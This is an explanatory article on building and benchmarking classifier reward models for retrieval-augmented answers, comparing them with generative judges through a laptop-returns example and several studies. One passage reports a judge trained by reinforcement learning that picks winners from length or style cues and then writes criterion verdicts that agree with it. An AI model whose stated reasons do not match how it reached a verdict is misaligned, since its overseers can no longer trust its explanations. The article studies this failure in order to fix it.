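# Classifier-based reward models for contextual settings: building them and benchmarking them

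## What a contextual reward model has to score

A reward model scores a language model's answer, and a higher score means a better answer. A contextual reward model scores answers that must be based on material supplied with the question, called the context, such as retrieved documents or a text to summarise. The most familiar example is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them.

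Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's RAG assistant how long she has to return a laptop. The search step finds one passage of the shop's policy, which allows returns within 14 days of delivery but lets the shop keep 10% of the price if the customer has opened the box. The assistant drafts two answers. The first is "You have a full 30 days from delivery to return your laptop, and we'll email you a prepaid label so that it costs you nothing." The second is "14 days from delivery. If you have opened the box, the shop keeps 10%."

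The passage contradicts the 30-day draft's return period and doesn't support its prepaid label, so the other draft is better. A reader who saw only the question and the two drafts would probably choose the 30-day one, because it is warmer and thirty days is a believable return period. If the passage instead granted 30 days, a free label and no fee, the 30-day draft would be the better one, even though neither draft had changed. An evaluator that ignores the passage would prefer the same draft in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

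A contextual reward model may have to score two answers that have the same tone and differ only in one fact. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of answers to the question of which Act introduced cyberstalking offences. The answers are identical except that one names the Crimes (Stalking) Act 2003 and the other the Crimes Amendment Act 2001. Choosing between them requires the retrieved passages or prior knowledge of Victorian criminal law.

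### From an answer to a number

Developers put reward scores to several uses, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for general reward models, list reinforcement learning, data filtering and selection among answers at the time of use. Selection is the simplest. The assistant writes N answers to the customer's question, the reward model scores each, and the customer sees only the top one, a procedure known as best-of-N. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, built a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour and used it to choose among eight answers. The average grade rose to 3.89 out of 5, from 3.60 for a random pick. (The same automatic grader had labelled their training data, so the real gain may be smaller.)

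For data filtering, a developer scores existing answers and discards the low-scoring ones before training a model on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scoring errors do more damage here. A reward model that scores the 30-day answer higher would let through only one bad answer at a time in selection, but as a training signal it would make the assistant more likely to invent return policies.

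A classifier reward model scores an answer without generating text. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model as a text classifier that evaluates a response to a given prompt, and the usual software for building one is a text-classification wrapper with a single output. The developer starts from an ordinary language model and joins the instructions, context, question and answer into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. In a model that works from left to right, the last token's hidden state can draw on everything before it, so it can represent the whole sequence. A small added layer, the linear head, multiplies each component of that hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results to give a single score, s(c, q, r), for context c, question q and answer r.

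Classifier-based reward models are built in much the same way at different sizes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model made of a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer. Yuan and colleagues put the same kind of predictor on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

At first the weights in the head mean nothing, and training has to give them a meaning. The training data are preference pairs: two answers to the same question and context, with one marked as better. Call the better answer r⁺ and the worse one r⁻. The usual objective goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and the chance that i beats j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as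 e raised to the power of a score turns this into a function of the difference between the two scores:

P(r⁺ beats r⁻) = σ( s(c, q, r⁺) − s(c, q, r⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( s(c, q, r⁺) − s(c, q, r⁻) )

In the laptop pair, the 14-day answer is marked as better. If an untrained or badly trained model scores it 1.1 and the 30-day answer 1.9, the difference is −0.8, so the model gives the correct preference a probability of σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31, and the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. If training moves the scores to 2.4 and 0.4, the difference is 2.0, the probability rises to about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. A tie would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each pair's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change the weights most, and pairs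 that it ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change them.

Training usually stops after one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports its best reward model results after one pass, though Malik and colleagues found that a longer run can help.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both laptop scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. Both answers in a pair share the same question and context, so the loss never compares answers to different questions and does not give their scores a common zero. A score of 1.1 therefore does not mean "acceptable", and a developer who filters data with one cut-off for all questions is assuming that scores are comparable across questions, which the loss does not enforce. The raw scale is arbitrary too. Before using their scores in reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues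 centred them on the median from a validation set, divided by a measure of spread and mapped the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The other property is that the score depends on the context. Including the context as an input to s(c, q, r) does not guarantee this. For example, if the better answers in the training pairs are also shorter, a model can reduce the loss by favoring shorter answers and ignoring the documents.

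The main alternative is a generative judge, a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after an explanation and often by comparing two answers. The developer can state the judging criteria in the prompt.

### Four things that "better" can mean

The 30-day answer had two faults of the same kind, a wrong period and an invented label, but answers can fail in other ways. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test set ContextualJudgeBench, distinguishes four criteria: refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

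Refusal means declining to answer because the context lacks the evidence. If the search step had found only the shop's policy on phones, the right reply would have been that the policy gives no return period for laptops. That reply is wrong when the context includes the laptop passage, so a refusal cannot be judged by its wording alone. When Xu and colleagues had a language model write refusals for their test set, they asked it to name what was missing. In one of their examples, the context covers cooking temperatures, and the refusal identifies altitude and humidity as the missing information for a baking question. They include refusal in question answering but not in summarisation, where the user supplies both the text and the instruction and refusals are rare. Declining a harmful request is a separate matter, which general benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* test under safety.

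Faithfulness is the degree to which the context supports the claims in an answer. The passage supports both claims in the 14-day answer and neither claim in the 30-day one. Answers that mix supported and unsupported claims are harder to score. Xu and colleagues give an example about the 2015 NBA draft, in which the answer correctly reports from the documents that the Minnesota Timberwolves won the first pick, then adds a claim about a later Los Angeles Lakers pick that nobody could verify from the context. Franzone and colleagues label a whole answer unsupported if the context does not support its main conclusion, and partially supported if only a side remark is unsupported.

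An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the shop has since changed its policy and the search step returned the old page, the 14-day answer is still faithful. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a reward model that labels the two properties separately for each sentence, with a class for sentences that are faithful but incorrect because the source is wrong or outdated. The instructions printed in the paper are careful but still leave the boundary of faithfulness unclear. They count a reasonable inference from the source as faithful, but a few lines later they list reasonable inferences under "unfaithful but correct". Franzone and colleagues also assess correctness separately, checking it against a reference answer, because a legal answer can rest on the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong conclusion.

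Completeness is the degree to which an answer covers the essential information in the context. "You have 14 days" is faithful, but it leaves out the fee for an opened box. Xu and colleagues define completeness in two ways. In their description of the test set, the more complete answer covers everything essential to a thorough and useful reply, so leaving out the fee arguably makes this answer incomplete. In their instructions to judges, an answer is complete if it addresses all aspects of the question. This one does, because the customer asked only how long she had.

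A system optimised only for faithfulness would learn to leave things out, because the safest answer is a single well-supported claim. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports an example from a benchmark with a complete record of the relevant facts. The frontier model with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of those facts, and the ranking of models changed when the score included coverage.

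A concise answer contains nothing that the user didn't ask for, even if it is true. An answer that gives the 14 days and the fee and then adds the return period for phones may be entirely faithful and complete, but it is too long. Xu and colleagues also count repetition and needless stylistic detail as failures of conciseness. Franzone and colleagues dropped the criterion, partly because they found it often subjective in legal question answering. The laptop example suggests that the same problem arises outside law, since a customer needs to know about the 10% fee only if they have opened the box. Xu and colleagues handle conflicts between criteria by ranking refusal first, then faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. A lower criterion decides only between answers that are equal on the higher ones.

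### The gap as of 2025

Xu and colleagues focused on generative judges, which they considered the most flexible evaluators for taking in context and specifying a criterion. In their limitations section, they wrote that they knew of no contextual reward models. They acknowledged that context can be included in a reward model's input, but wrote that "it is unclear how to derive criteria-specific rewards from current models". They suggested developing and benchmarking classifier-based reward models for contextual settings as future work.

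Getting an evaluator to use a long context is harder than supplying it. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative reward models on pairs of answers to questions about documents. One model was right nearly every time with contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Some of the failures on long inputs were badly formatted verdicts, which a scalar head cannot produce, so the result does not carry over directly to classifier models.

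The more serious problem is that the scores aren't separated by criterion. A faithfulness score would fall when an answer gains an unsupported claim and stay the same when it only loses a useful detail. The laptop scores of 1.9 and 1.1 don't isolate faithfulness in this way. The 30-day answer might have scored 0.8 higher because of its friendliness, its length or its promise of a free label. A shop that would accept curt answers as long as they were faithful can't tell from the score which answer it would prefer, or use the score to train a model towards that preference.

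Researchers have since trained contextual reward models. For example, *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, September 2025) used a scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss. Franzone and colleagues trained theirs for legal questions a year later. Most of these models return one overall score.

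## How a classifier reward model differs from a generative judge

If the electronics shop decides it cares only about faithfulness, a developer can write that into a generative judge's prompt, but with a classifier reward model they have to change the training pairs and retrain the model.

Classifier reward models and generative judges differ because they have different output layers. A generative judge keeps the language model's next-token prediction layer, so its verdict is text, and earlier instruction training has taught it to write different text when the instructions change. Xu and colleagues' standard prompt contains the evaluation rules, the question, both answers and the context. The model must write its reasoning and then "A" or "B". Replacing a rule about faithfulness with one about brevity changes the task without changing any weights.

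The Bradley–Terry loss that trains a classifier depends on which answer won, not why, so the classifier learns whatever criteria separated the better answers from the worse ones in the training data. A developer can type "judge only faithfulness" above the laptop passage, but if that sentence never appeared in training, or appeared above every pair, the model had no way to learn to rank answers differently because of it. Xu and colleagues count it as a drawback of reward models that a developer cannot instruct them to consider the context or to follow a given order of criteria. Developers might remove this drawback by building training pairs whose winner changes with the instruction.

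### How closely a judge follows a new criterion

Writing a criterion into the prompt helps only if it affects the model's verdict. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 generative models, 11 fine-tuned as judges and 9 general-purpose, on 2,000 pairs of answers. Each pair tests one of the four criteria. The standard prompt lists the criteria in order of priority, and the model has to work out which one separates the two answers. A second prompt names only the relevant criterion.

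Averaged over the 20 models, the share of pairs that a model got right in both orders rose from 39.9% to 45.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from conciseness, where the average rose from 21% to 54% in question answering and from 27% to 39% in summarisation. The second prompt also said that answers should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for, which may have helped on its own. Naming faithfulness moved the average by less than half a point in both tasks.

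When the prompt asked whether a refusal was valid, the models gained about 13 points on questions that the context could not answer and lost about 14 on questions that it could. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, was the extreme case. It got 93.6% of the first group right and none of the second, because it preferred the refusal whether or not the context contained the answer. In the shop example, it would choose "the policy gives no return period for laptops" even with the laptop passage in its input.

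Newer judges can also fail to adjust when the policy changes. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on labeling user requests as safe or unsafe under different written policies. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on sensitive subjects was unsafe. On the paper's multilingual test set, following the altered policies required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one.

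The judges followed the altered definitions much better without the word "safe". When Alloula and colleagues asked for a label of 1 or 2 instead, the number of changed verdicts more than doubled. They conclude that the models understood the new rules but that a boundary learned in training outweighed them. Judging the safety of requests is very different from judging retrieved documents, and models' judgments of completeness may be less fixed than their judgments of self-harm. Still, a developer who gives a familiar criterion an unusual definition should check that verdicts change when the definition does.

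The contextual results suggest that a judge's training data also limits the criteria it can apply, though far less strictly than a classifier's. Xu and colleagues compared judges with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Llama-3.1-70B recognised 48.0% of the correct refusals in both orders, while SFRJudge-70B, a judge built on it, recognised 32.4%, although it did better on most of the other tests. The researchers suspect that the judge's training data contained few correct refusals.

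### One answer at a time or two together

A classifier scores the 30-day draft and the 14-day draft separately, and the developer then compares the scores. This makes some faults harder to detect. To mark down "You have 14 days" for leaving out the fee, the classifier has to find the fee in the passage and determine that it matters. A judge that compares two answers may also have the fuller one in its input, which shows what is missing. Many judges can also rate a single answer, but Xu and colleagues had the judge compare pairs, which earlier work had found to agree better with human judgement.

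When a generative judge compares two answers in one prompt, its verdict can depend on which comes first. A classifier avoids this error because it scores each answer without seeing the other. Xu and colleagues tested judges on every pair in both orders. OpenAI's o1, the best model in their test, was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs and in at least one order on 68.3%, so its verdict changed with the order on 13% of pairs. OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter judge, was right in both orders on 32.6% and in at least one on 73.1%, so its verdict changed on about 40%. The OpenAI models favoured the second answer and the Llama models the first.

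Scoring each answer separately also puts any number of answers into a single ranking. If the classifier gives three drafts 2.4, 1.1 and 0.4, they rank in that order. Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which the first draft beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The developer then needs another rule to choose a winner.

Classifiers handle ties worse than judges do. Two scores are almost never equal, so a classifier ranks even two equally good answers, and the developer has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. A judge can write "tie" if the prompt allows it. Xu and colleagues did not allow ties, since every pair in their test had a better answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that may declare a tie on each criterion but must choose a winner overall. When they removed the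 tie option, the judge's average accuracy on two general benchmarks fell from 79.7% to 79.4%.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Coman and colleagues compared the computing resources that classifiers and judges need per score, which depend on model size and hardware. The number of steps gives a rough comparison. To rank eight drafts, a classifier processes eight inputs and generates no text. A judge that compares every draft with every other makes 28 comparisons, or 56 in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 7, or 14 in both orders. The judge also writes a verdict for each comparison, one token at a time. Chen and colleagues allowed their judge up to 2,048 tokens in training.

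Using more compute for judging did not reliably improve the results. Xu and colleagues found that a majority vote over ten verdicts from the same judge made little difference, and a majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three. Asking the model to write its own criteria first raised GPT-4o's score from 45.8% to 51.4% but lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 38.8% to 37.4%.

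### Whether the explanation can be trusted

A classifier gives a score without a reason. A judge's explanation can at least show that the verdict rested on the wrong thing.

Xu and colleagues used such explanations to check whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reasons. For six models that write explanations, they gave GPT-4o the explanation for each correct verdict and asked whether the verdict rested mainly on the criterion the pair was meant to test. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average when they counted only verdicts that were correct for the right reason. The judges had usually decided refusal and faithfulness pairs on the right criterion, but they had often decided completeness and conciseness pairs on a different one. For instance, a judge might choose the answer that includes the 10% fee because that answer sounds more professional.

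That figure depends on how GPT-4o read the explanations, and a stricter or more lenient reader would give a different one. Classifiers have no comparable figure. A classifier that gets 60% of pairs right may be relying on the wrong criterion just as often, but it writes no explanation for the developer to check.

A judge's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues studied judges that write a list of criteria for the question, give a verdict of A, B or tie on each one, and then choose an overall winner. They trained such a judge first on examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct overall winner. On a set of human-annotated comparisons, the reinforcement learning raised overall accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of the verdicts on single criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. They attribute this to the judge learning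 to pick a winner from cues such as length or style, and then filling in criterion verdicts that agreed with it.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained a second model that judges one criterion at a time. Its input contains the question, the two answers and that criterion, but not the judge's other verdicts or its overall choice. They froze this model and rewarded the judge for agreeing with it on each criterion. In the laptop pair, a judge that prefers the 14-day draft for its faithfulness would no longer be rewarded for also calling it friendlier. They also guided the judge's own lists of criteria with good example lists.

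With both changes, the judge's overall accuracy rose to 76.68% and its accuracy on single criteria to 65.75%, so it still got about a third of single-criterion verdicts wrong. Removing only the reward for agreeing with the second model lowered single-criterion accuracy to 56.45%, so most of the improvement came from that reward. Training mattered more than size for this job, since a trained model with 4 billion parameters gave better results than an untrained one with 32 billion. Another language model converted the human feedback into reference verdicts and calculated these scores, so they include some of its errors. The data were general requests rather than questions with retrieved documents.

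### Comparing accuracy on the same test

In the closest comparison of the two kinds of evaluator, Coman and colleagues trained both on the same 4,000 preference pairs, built from question-answering data. The generative version learned to write A or B to label the better answer. On the test by Xu and colleagues, the 24-billion-parameter classifier scored 75.2% and the generative version of the same model scored 50.4%.

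The 25-point gap is misleading because the two scores use different measures. The classifier's result is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, and random guessing gives 50%. The judge's result is consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing separately each time gives 25%. Coman and colleagues report both chance levels, but they call both measures "consistent accuracy" and rank the models by the raw percentages.

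A rough correction measures how far each score has moved from chance towards a perfect result:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A model that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The 24-billion-parameter classifier scores (75.2 − 50) / 50 ≈ 0.50, and the generative version scores (50.4 − 25) / 75 ≈ 0.34. The last column of the table below uses a different method, explained after the table.

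| Model | Type | Reported score | Chance | Corrected score | Mean accuracy over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee, 24B | classifier | 75.2% | 50% | 0.50 | 75.2% |
| RAGferee, 24B, generative version | judge | 50.4% | 25% | 0.34 | at most 75.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | judge | 55.3% | 25% | 0.40 | 61.8% |
| Skywork, 27B | classifier | 59.7% | 50% | 0.19 | 59.7% |

The RAGferee classifier still scores higher than its generative version after the correction. With 14 billion parameters, the classifier scored 72.2% and the generative version 53.9%, and their corrected scores are 0.44 and 0.39. The lead is smaller at some other model sizes.

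The corrected scores also do not clearly support Coman and colleagues' claim that general classifiers, trained without contextual data, generally do better than generative models. On the raw scores, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier, trained on 80,000 general preference pairs, beats o1 by 59.7% to 55.3%. After the correction, it scores 0.19 against o1's 0.40. It also falls behind the generative version of RAGferee, which Coman and colleagues place below the general classifiers. The claim holds better for the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, where the classifier scores 0.19 and the judge 0.10.

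The correction crudely assumes that a model reliably picks the better response for some pairs and picks at random for the rest, with a new random pick each time the order changes. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier clearly doesn't behave like that. It ranked the better response first on only 8% of the pairs where refusing was correct, whereas picking at random would have given about 50%. It had learned a strong preference for answers over refusals.

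The assumption fails for o1 as well. If o1 had always judged 40% of the pairs correctly and guessed on the rest, its verdict would have changed with the order on about 30% of pairs and been wrong in both orders on about 15%. Instead, its verdict changed on 13% and was wrong in both orders on about 32%. Most of o1's errors came from choosing the worse answer in both orders, so the correction makes o1 look better than it is.

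Accuracy in a single order is a better basis for comparison, because chance is 50% for both kinds of model. A judge's average accuracy over the two orders is the mean of two figures that Xu and colleagues report: the share of pairs it got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. This works because adding the two shares counts every correct verdict once. For o1, the average is (55.3 + 68.3) / 2 = 61.8%.

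In an appendix, Xu and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier with the context added to the question, and it scored 59.3%. The raw score for o1 is 4.4 points lower, but its accuracy averaged over the two answer orders is 2.5 points higher. The appendix shows a larger lead for o1 because it reports each judge's accuracy in the order that gave the higher score. Those scores were 66.2% for o1 and 62.1% for SFRJudge-70B. A developer who doesn't know which answer is better can't choose the favourable order, so the average is the fairer figure.

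For the generative version of RAGferee, only the consistent accuracy of 50.4% is available. Its average accuracy over the two orders could be at most (50.4 + 100) / 2 = 75.2%, which would tie with the classifier, if it got every remaining pair right in exactly one order. If its verdicts changed with the order as often as o1's did, it would average about 57%, and if they changed as often as those of OffsetBias, about 71%. The classifier is probably more accurate at this size, but it is unclear by how much.

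The result applies to a narrow kind of judge, because Coman and colleagues trained the generative version to write only its label, without first working through the passage. They suggest adding written reasoning or reinforcement learning as future work. Reasoning may matter, since Xu and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training in reasoning scored 51.4%, compared with 47.0% for the original model.

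Xu and colleagues tested generative models available by early 2025, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores can't show how a judge built on a 2026 model would compare with a contextual classifier.

On general benchmarks, whether a newer judge outscores an older classifier depends on the test. Chen and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judge with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier. The classifier scored higher on RewardBench, a broad test of preferences (93.8% to 87.2%), but lower on RM-Bench, which penalises models that style can mislead (67.3% to 75.7%). RM-Bench is closer to the laptop problem, where a warm tone hides a wrong return period, but it doesn't test whether an answer agrees with a supplied document.

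### Use inside a training loop

Coman and colleagues chose to train classifiers because a classifier directly supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs for every answer. They tested how well the models rank pairs but not their performance as a training signal, which the researchers describe as an open question.

A judge that compares two answers picks a winner but doesn't give a score. The developer can compare each answer with several others and use its share of wins as the reward, but this means running those comparisons at every training step, and any effect of the order in which the answers are shown adds noise to the reward. The developer can avoid the comparisons by asking the judge to rate each answer on its own or by calculating a score from the probabilities of its verdict tokens.

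Some training methods only need to know which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a language model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The evaluator can label the pairs in advance, so a slow judge delays data preparation but not the training itself. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter assistant on pairs labelled by different evaluators, then averaged three win rates from two tests of general instruction-following. The assistant averaged 48.8% when trained with their 8-billion-parameter judge, and 47.1% and 42.2% with two classifiers. A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge gave 46.9%, slightly below the better classifier.

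## Why one preference score does not separate into criteria

Xu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to derive criterion-specific rewards from existing reward models, but they did not explain why. One reason is that preference labels record only which response won. Another is that the Bradley–Terry loss determines only the differences between scores. In addition, the usual order of priority among contextual criteria can produce contradictory rankings.

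### A label records the winner but not the reason

Suppose the electronics shop measures faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the laptop passage supports, and completeness as the share of the passage's two essential facts (the 14-day period and the 10% fee) that the answer includes. The answer "You have 14 days" then gets 1 for faithfulness and 0.5 for completeness.

The shop has three training pairs and two candidate scoring rules. One rule gives faithfulness a weight of 0.7 and completeness a weight of 0.3, and the other swaps the weights. For each pair, the table shows each rule's score for the first answer minus its score for the second.

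| First answer / second answer | Faithfulness 0.7, completeness 0.3 | Faithfulness 0.3, completeness 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: period and fee / 30 days and free label | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training: period and fee / period only | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Training: period only / period and free label | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| New: period only / period, fee and free label | 0.08 | −0.25 |

The first answer is better in all three training pairs, and both rules rank every pair correctly. Both also have a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.47, because their margins are the same three numbers in a different order. But on the new pair, one rule gives the higher score to the short answer, and the other gives it to the fuller answer with the invented label.

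Training would still produce a weighting, but the mix of pairs would determine it, not the shop's priorities. Among weightings that sum to 1, equal weights give the lowest loss on these three pairs, and they score the answer with the invented label higher. If the third training pair appears twice, putting all the weight on faithfulness gives the lowest loss, and the short answer scores higher. A real reward model can fit the pairs in even more ways, because it must learn its own features from the text and can also use length or tone.

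More data of the same kind may not help separate the criteria, because better answers tend to be better in several ways at once. Xu and colleagues examined 411 pairs of summaries that annotators had scored on each criterion and, separately, overall. The overall winner was at least as factual in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89% and had less irrelevant information in 74%. When one summary is better in several ways, many different weightings of the criteria would usually make it the overall winner.

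Pairs in which the criteria conflict are more informative but also the hardest to label. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite an agreement rate of only about 65% between annotators choosing between two answers. They attribute much of the ambiguity to unstated assumptions about what the user wants. To study it, they generated more than 20,000 examples in which changing the stated criterion reverses the preference between the same two answers. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion rewards verified nutritional and historical facts and the other rewards attention to the food industry, so a label without the criterion would be close to meaningless.

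Pitis and colleagues also prove that a model's error in the score difference is at most its error under the correct criterion plus the change caused by assuming a different one. In the laptop example, a model could measure faithfulness and completeness perfectly and still be wrong by 0.33 on the new pair, because it assumed the other set of weights.

A forced choice does not record whether the annotator was undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that can conflict. It shows that Bradley–Terry models correspond to a special case in which all the evidence reduces to one score difference, and indecision becomes random noise between two definite answers. In the paper's simulations, learning people's preferences took considerably fewer questions when they could report indecision.

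A written list of criteria has the same gap if it doesn't say how to resolve conflicts between them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026) describe two answers about how to get to a campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other is short and picks one option. Each passes two of the four criteria, and the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights but loses by the same margin under another. They count a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting gives the same winner.

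A generative judge can at least decline to choose, although many don't. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, the exact outcome on each criterion. They told the models to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted and not to use majority voting. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, the choice followed the banned majority rule.

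With reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, under criteria with no stated trade-off, it chose a winner without declaring its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A classifier reward model cannot declare an assumption, and it scores both answers whether or not its training data settled the trade-off.

### Scores have no common zero

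A developer could remove this ambiguity by labelling pairs on faithfulness alone. The resulting score would rank answers by faithfulness, but zero would still not mark the same level of faithfulness for every context and question, as a cut-off such as "faithful if above 0" requires. This is because adding a different constant to the scores for each combination of context and question leaves the loss unchanged.

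Let g(c, q) be any function of the context and question, and add it to every score:

s′(c, q, r) = s(c, q, r) + g(c, q)

Both answers in a preference pair share the same context and question, so the shift cancels:

s′(c, q, r⁺) − s′(c, q, r⁻) = s(c, q, r⁺) + g(c, q) − s(c, q, r⁻) − g(c, q) = s(c, q, r⁺) − s(c, q, r⁻)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, so s and s′ have the same loss and accuracy on every pair. They also lead to the same best-of-N choices, so collecting more pairs cannot show which scale is right.

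In the earlier laptop example, the 14-day answer scored 2.4 and the 30-day answer 0.4, so both would pass a cut-off at 0. Subtracting 1.4 from both scores gives 1.0 and −1.0, so only the faithful 14-day answer passes. Subtracting 3 instead gives −0.6 and −2.6, so neither passes. The loss is 0.13 in all three cases.

A trained network's shifts are not random, and they can carry useful information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six general reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest reward scores. The kept answers averaged a helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

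Subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of generated answers left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but lowered the kept answers' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original per-prompt shifts had helped to identify prompts with better answers, even though a pairwise loss does not enforce this.

That doesn't make the scale reliable. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but essentially none of the variation in human ratings. A cut-off that kept 30% of answers on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of this increase may come from better answers in HelpSteer2 rather than a shift in the scale.

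Three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove that a loss comparing scores with ratings penalises arbitrary shifts, but at least two of those three models were among the five whose cut-off kept far more answers on the new dataset. The experiments measured general helpfulness, so the size of the problem for faithfulness scores is unknown.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In matched runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The version without the target was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% vs. 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

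A developer can set the missing zero point by scoring one reference answer for each question and context and subtracting that score from the scores of the other answers. This cancels g(c, q), so a score above 0 means "better than the reference". *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train models to be helpful and harmless. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for a model's sampled answers to the same prompt.

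For faithfulness, the shop would need a reference answer for each passage that is just faithful enough. If its reference answers were more faithful for laptops than for phones, the cut-off would be stricter for laptops too. Subtracting a reference score also removes useful differences between questions along with the arbitrary ones, as the drop in quality on HelpSteer illustrates.

### How the faithfulness-first order creates a cycle

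In the hierarchy used by Xu and colleagues, completeness matters only when two answers are equally faithful, so the same gain in completeness can decide one comparison and have no effect on another.

If completeness only breaks ties between equally faithful answers, its effect depends on how "equally faithful" is defined. When faithfulness is a decimal and equality must be exact, two answers will almost never tie, so completeness will almost never matter. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, also point out that no single score can represent this strict order when both criteria can take any real value.

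Coarser grades avoid this mathematical problem. If faithfulness moves in steps of 0.1 and completeness runs from 0 to 1, the score 11 × faithfulness + completeness reproduces the strict order, because the smallest step in faithfulness adds 1.1 to the score and completeness can add at most 1.

A more natural choice is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose the shop calls two answers equally faithful if their scores are within 0.05 of each other, and it has three drafts:

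| Draft | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.8 |

A and B differ by 0.04 in faithfulness, which counts as a tie, so B beats A on completeness. B and C also differ by 0.04, so C beats B on completeness. But A and C differ by 0.08, which is too much for a tie, so A beats C on faithfulness, and the three preferences form a cycle.

No scalar score can represent this cycle. A score would need s(B) > s(A) and s(C) > s(B), which imply s(C) > s(A), but the remaining comparison requires s(A) > s(C). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that a reward model can represent preferences only if they are transitive, meaning that if one answer beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

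A classifier trained on these three pairs can rank at most two of them correctly. The three margins always sum to zero, so raising the combined margin on two pairs lowers the margin on the third. For example, margins of 1 on the first two pairs force a margin of −2 on the third, for a total loss of 2.75. The total loss is lowest, at 2.08, when all three scores are equal, so a classifier that minimizes it learns nothing from the shop's rule, even though the shop applied that rule consistently.

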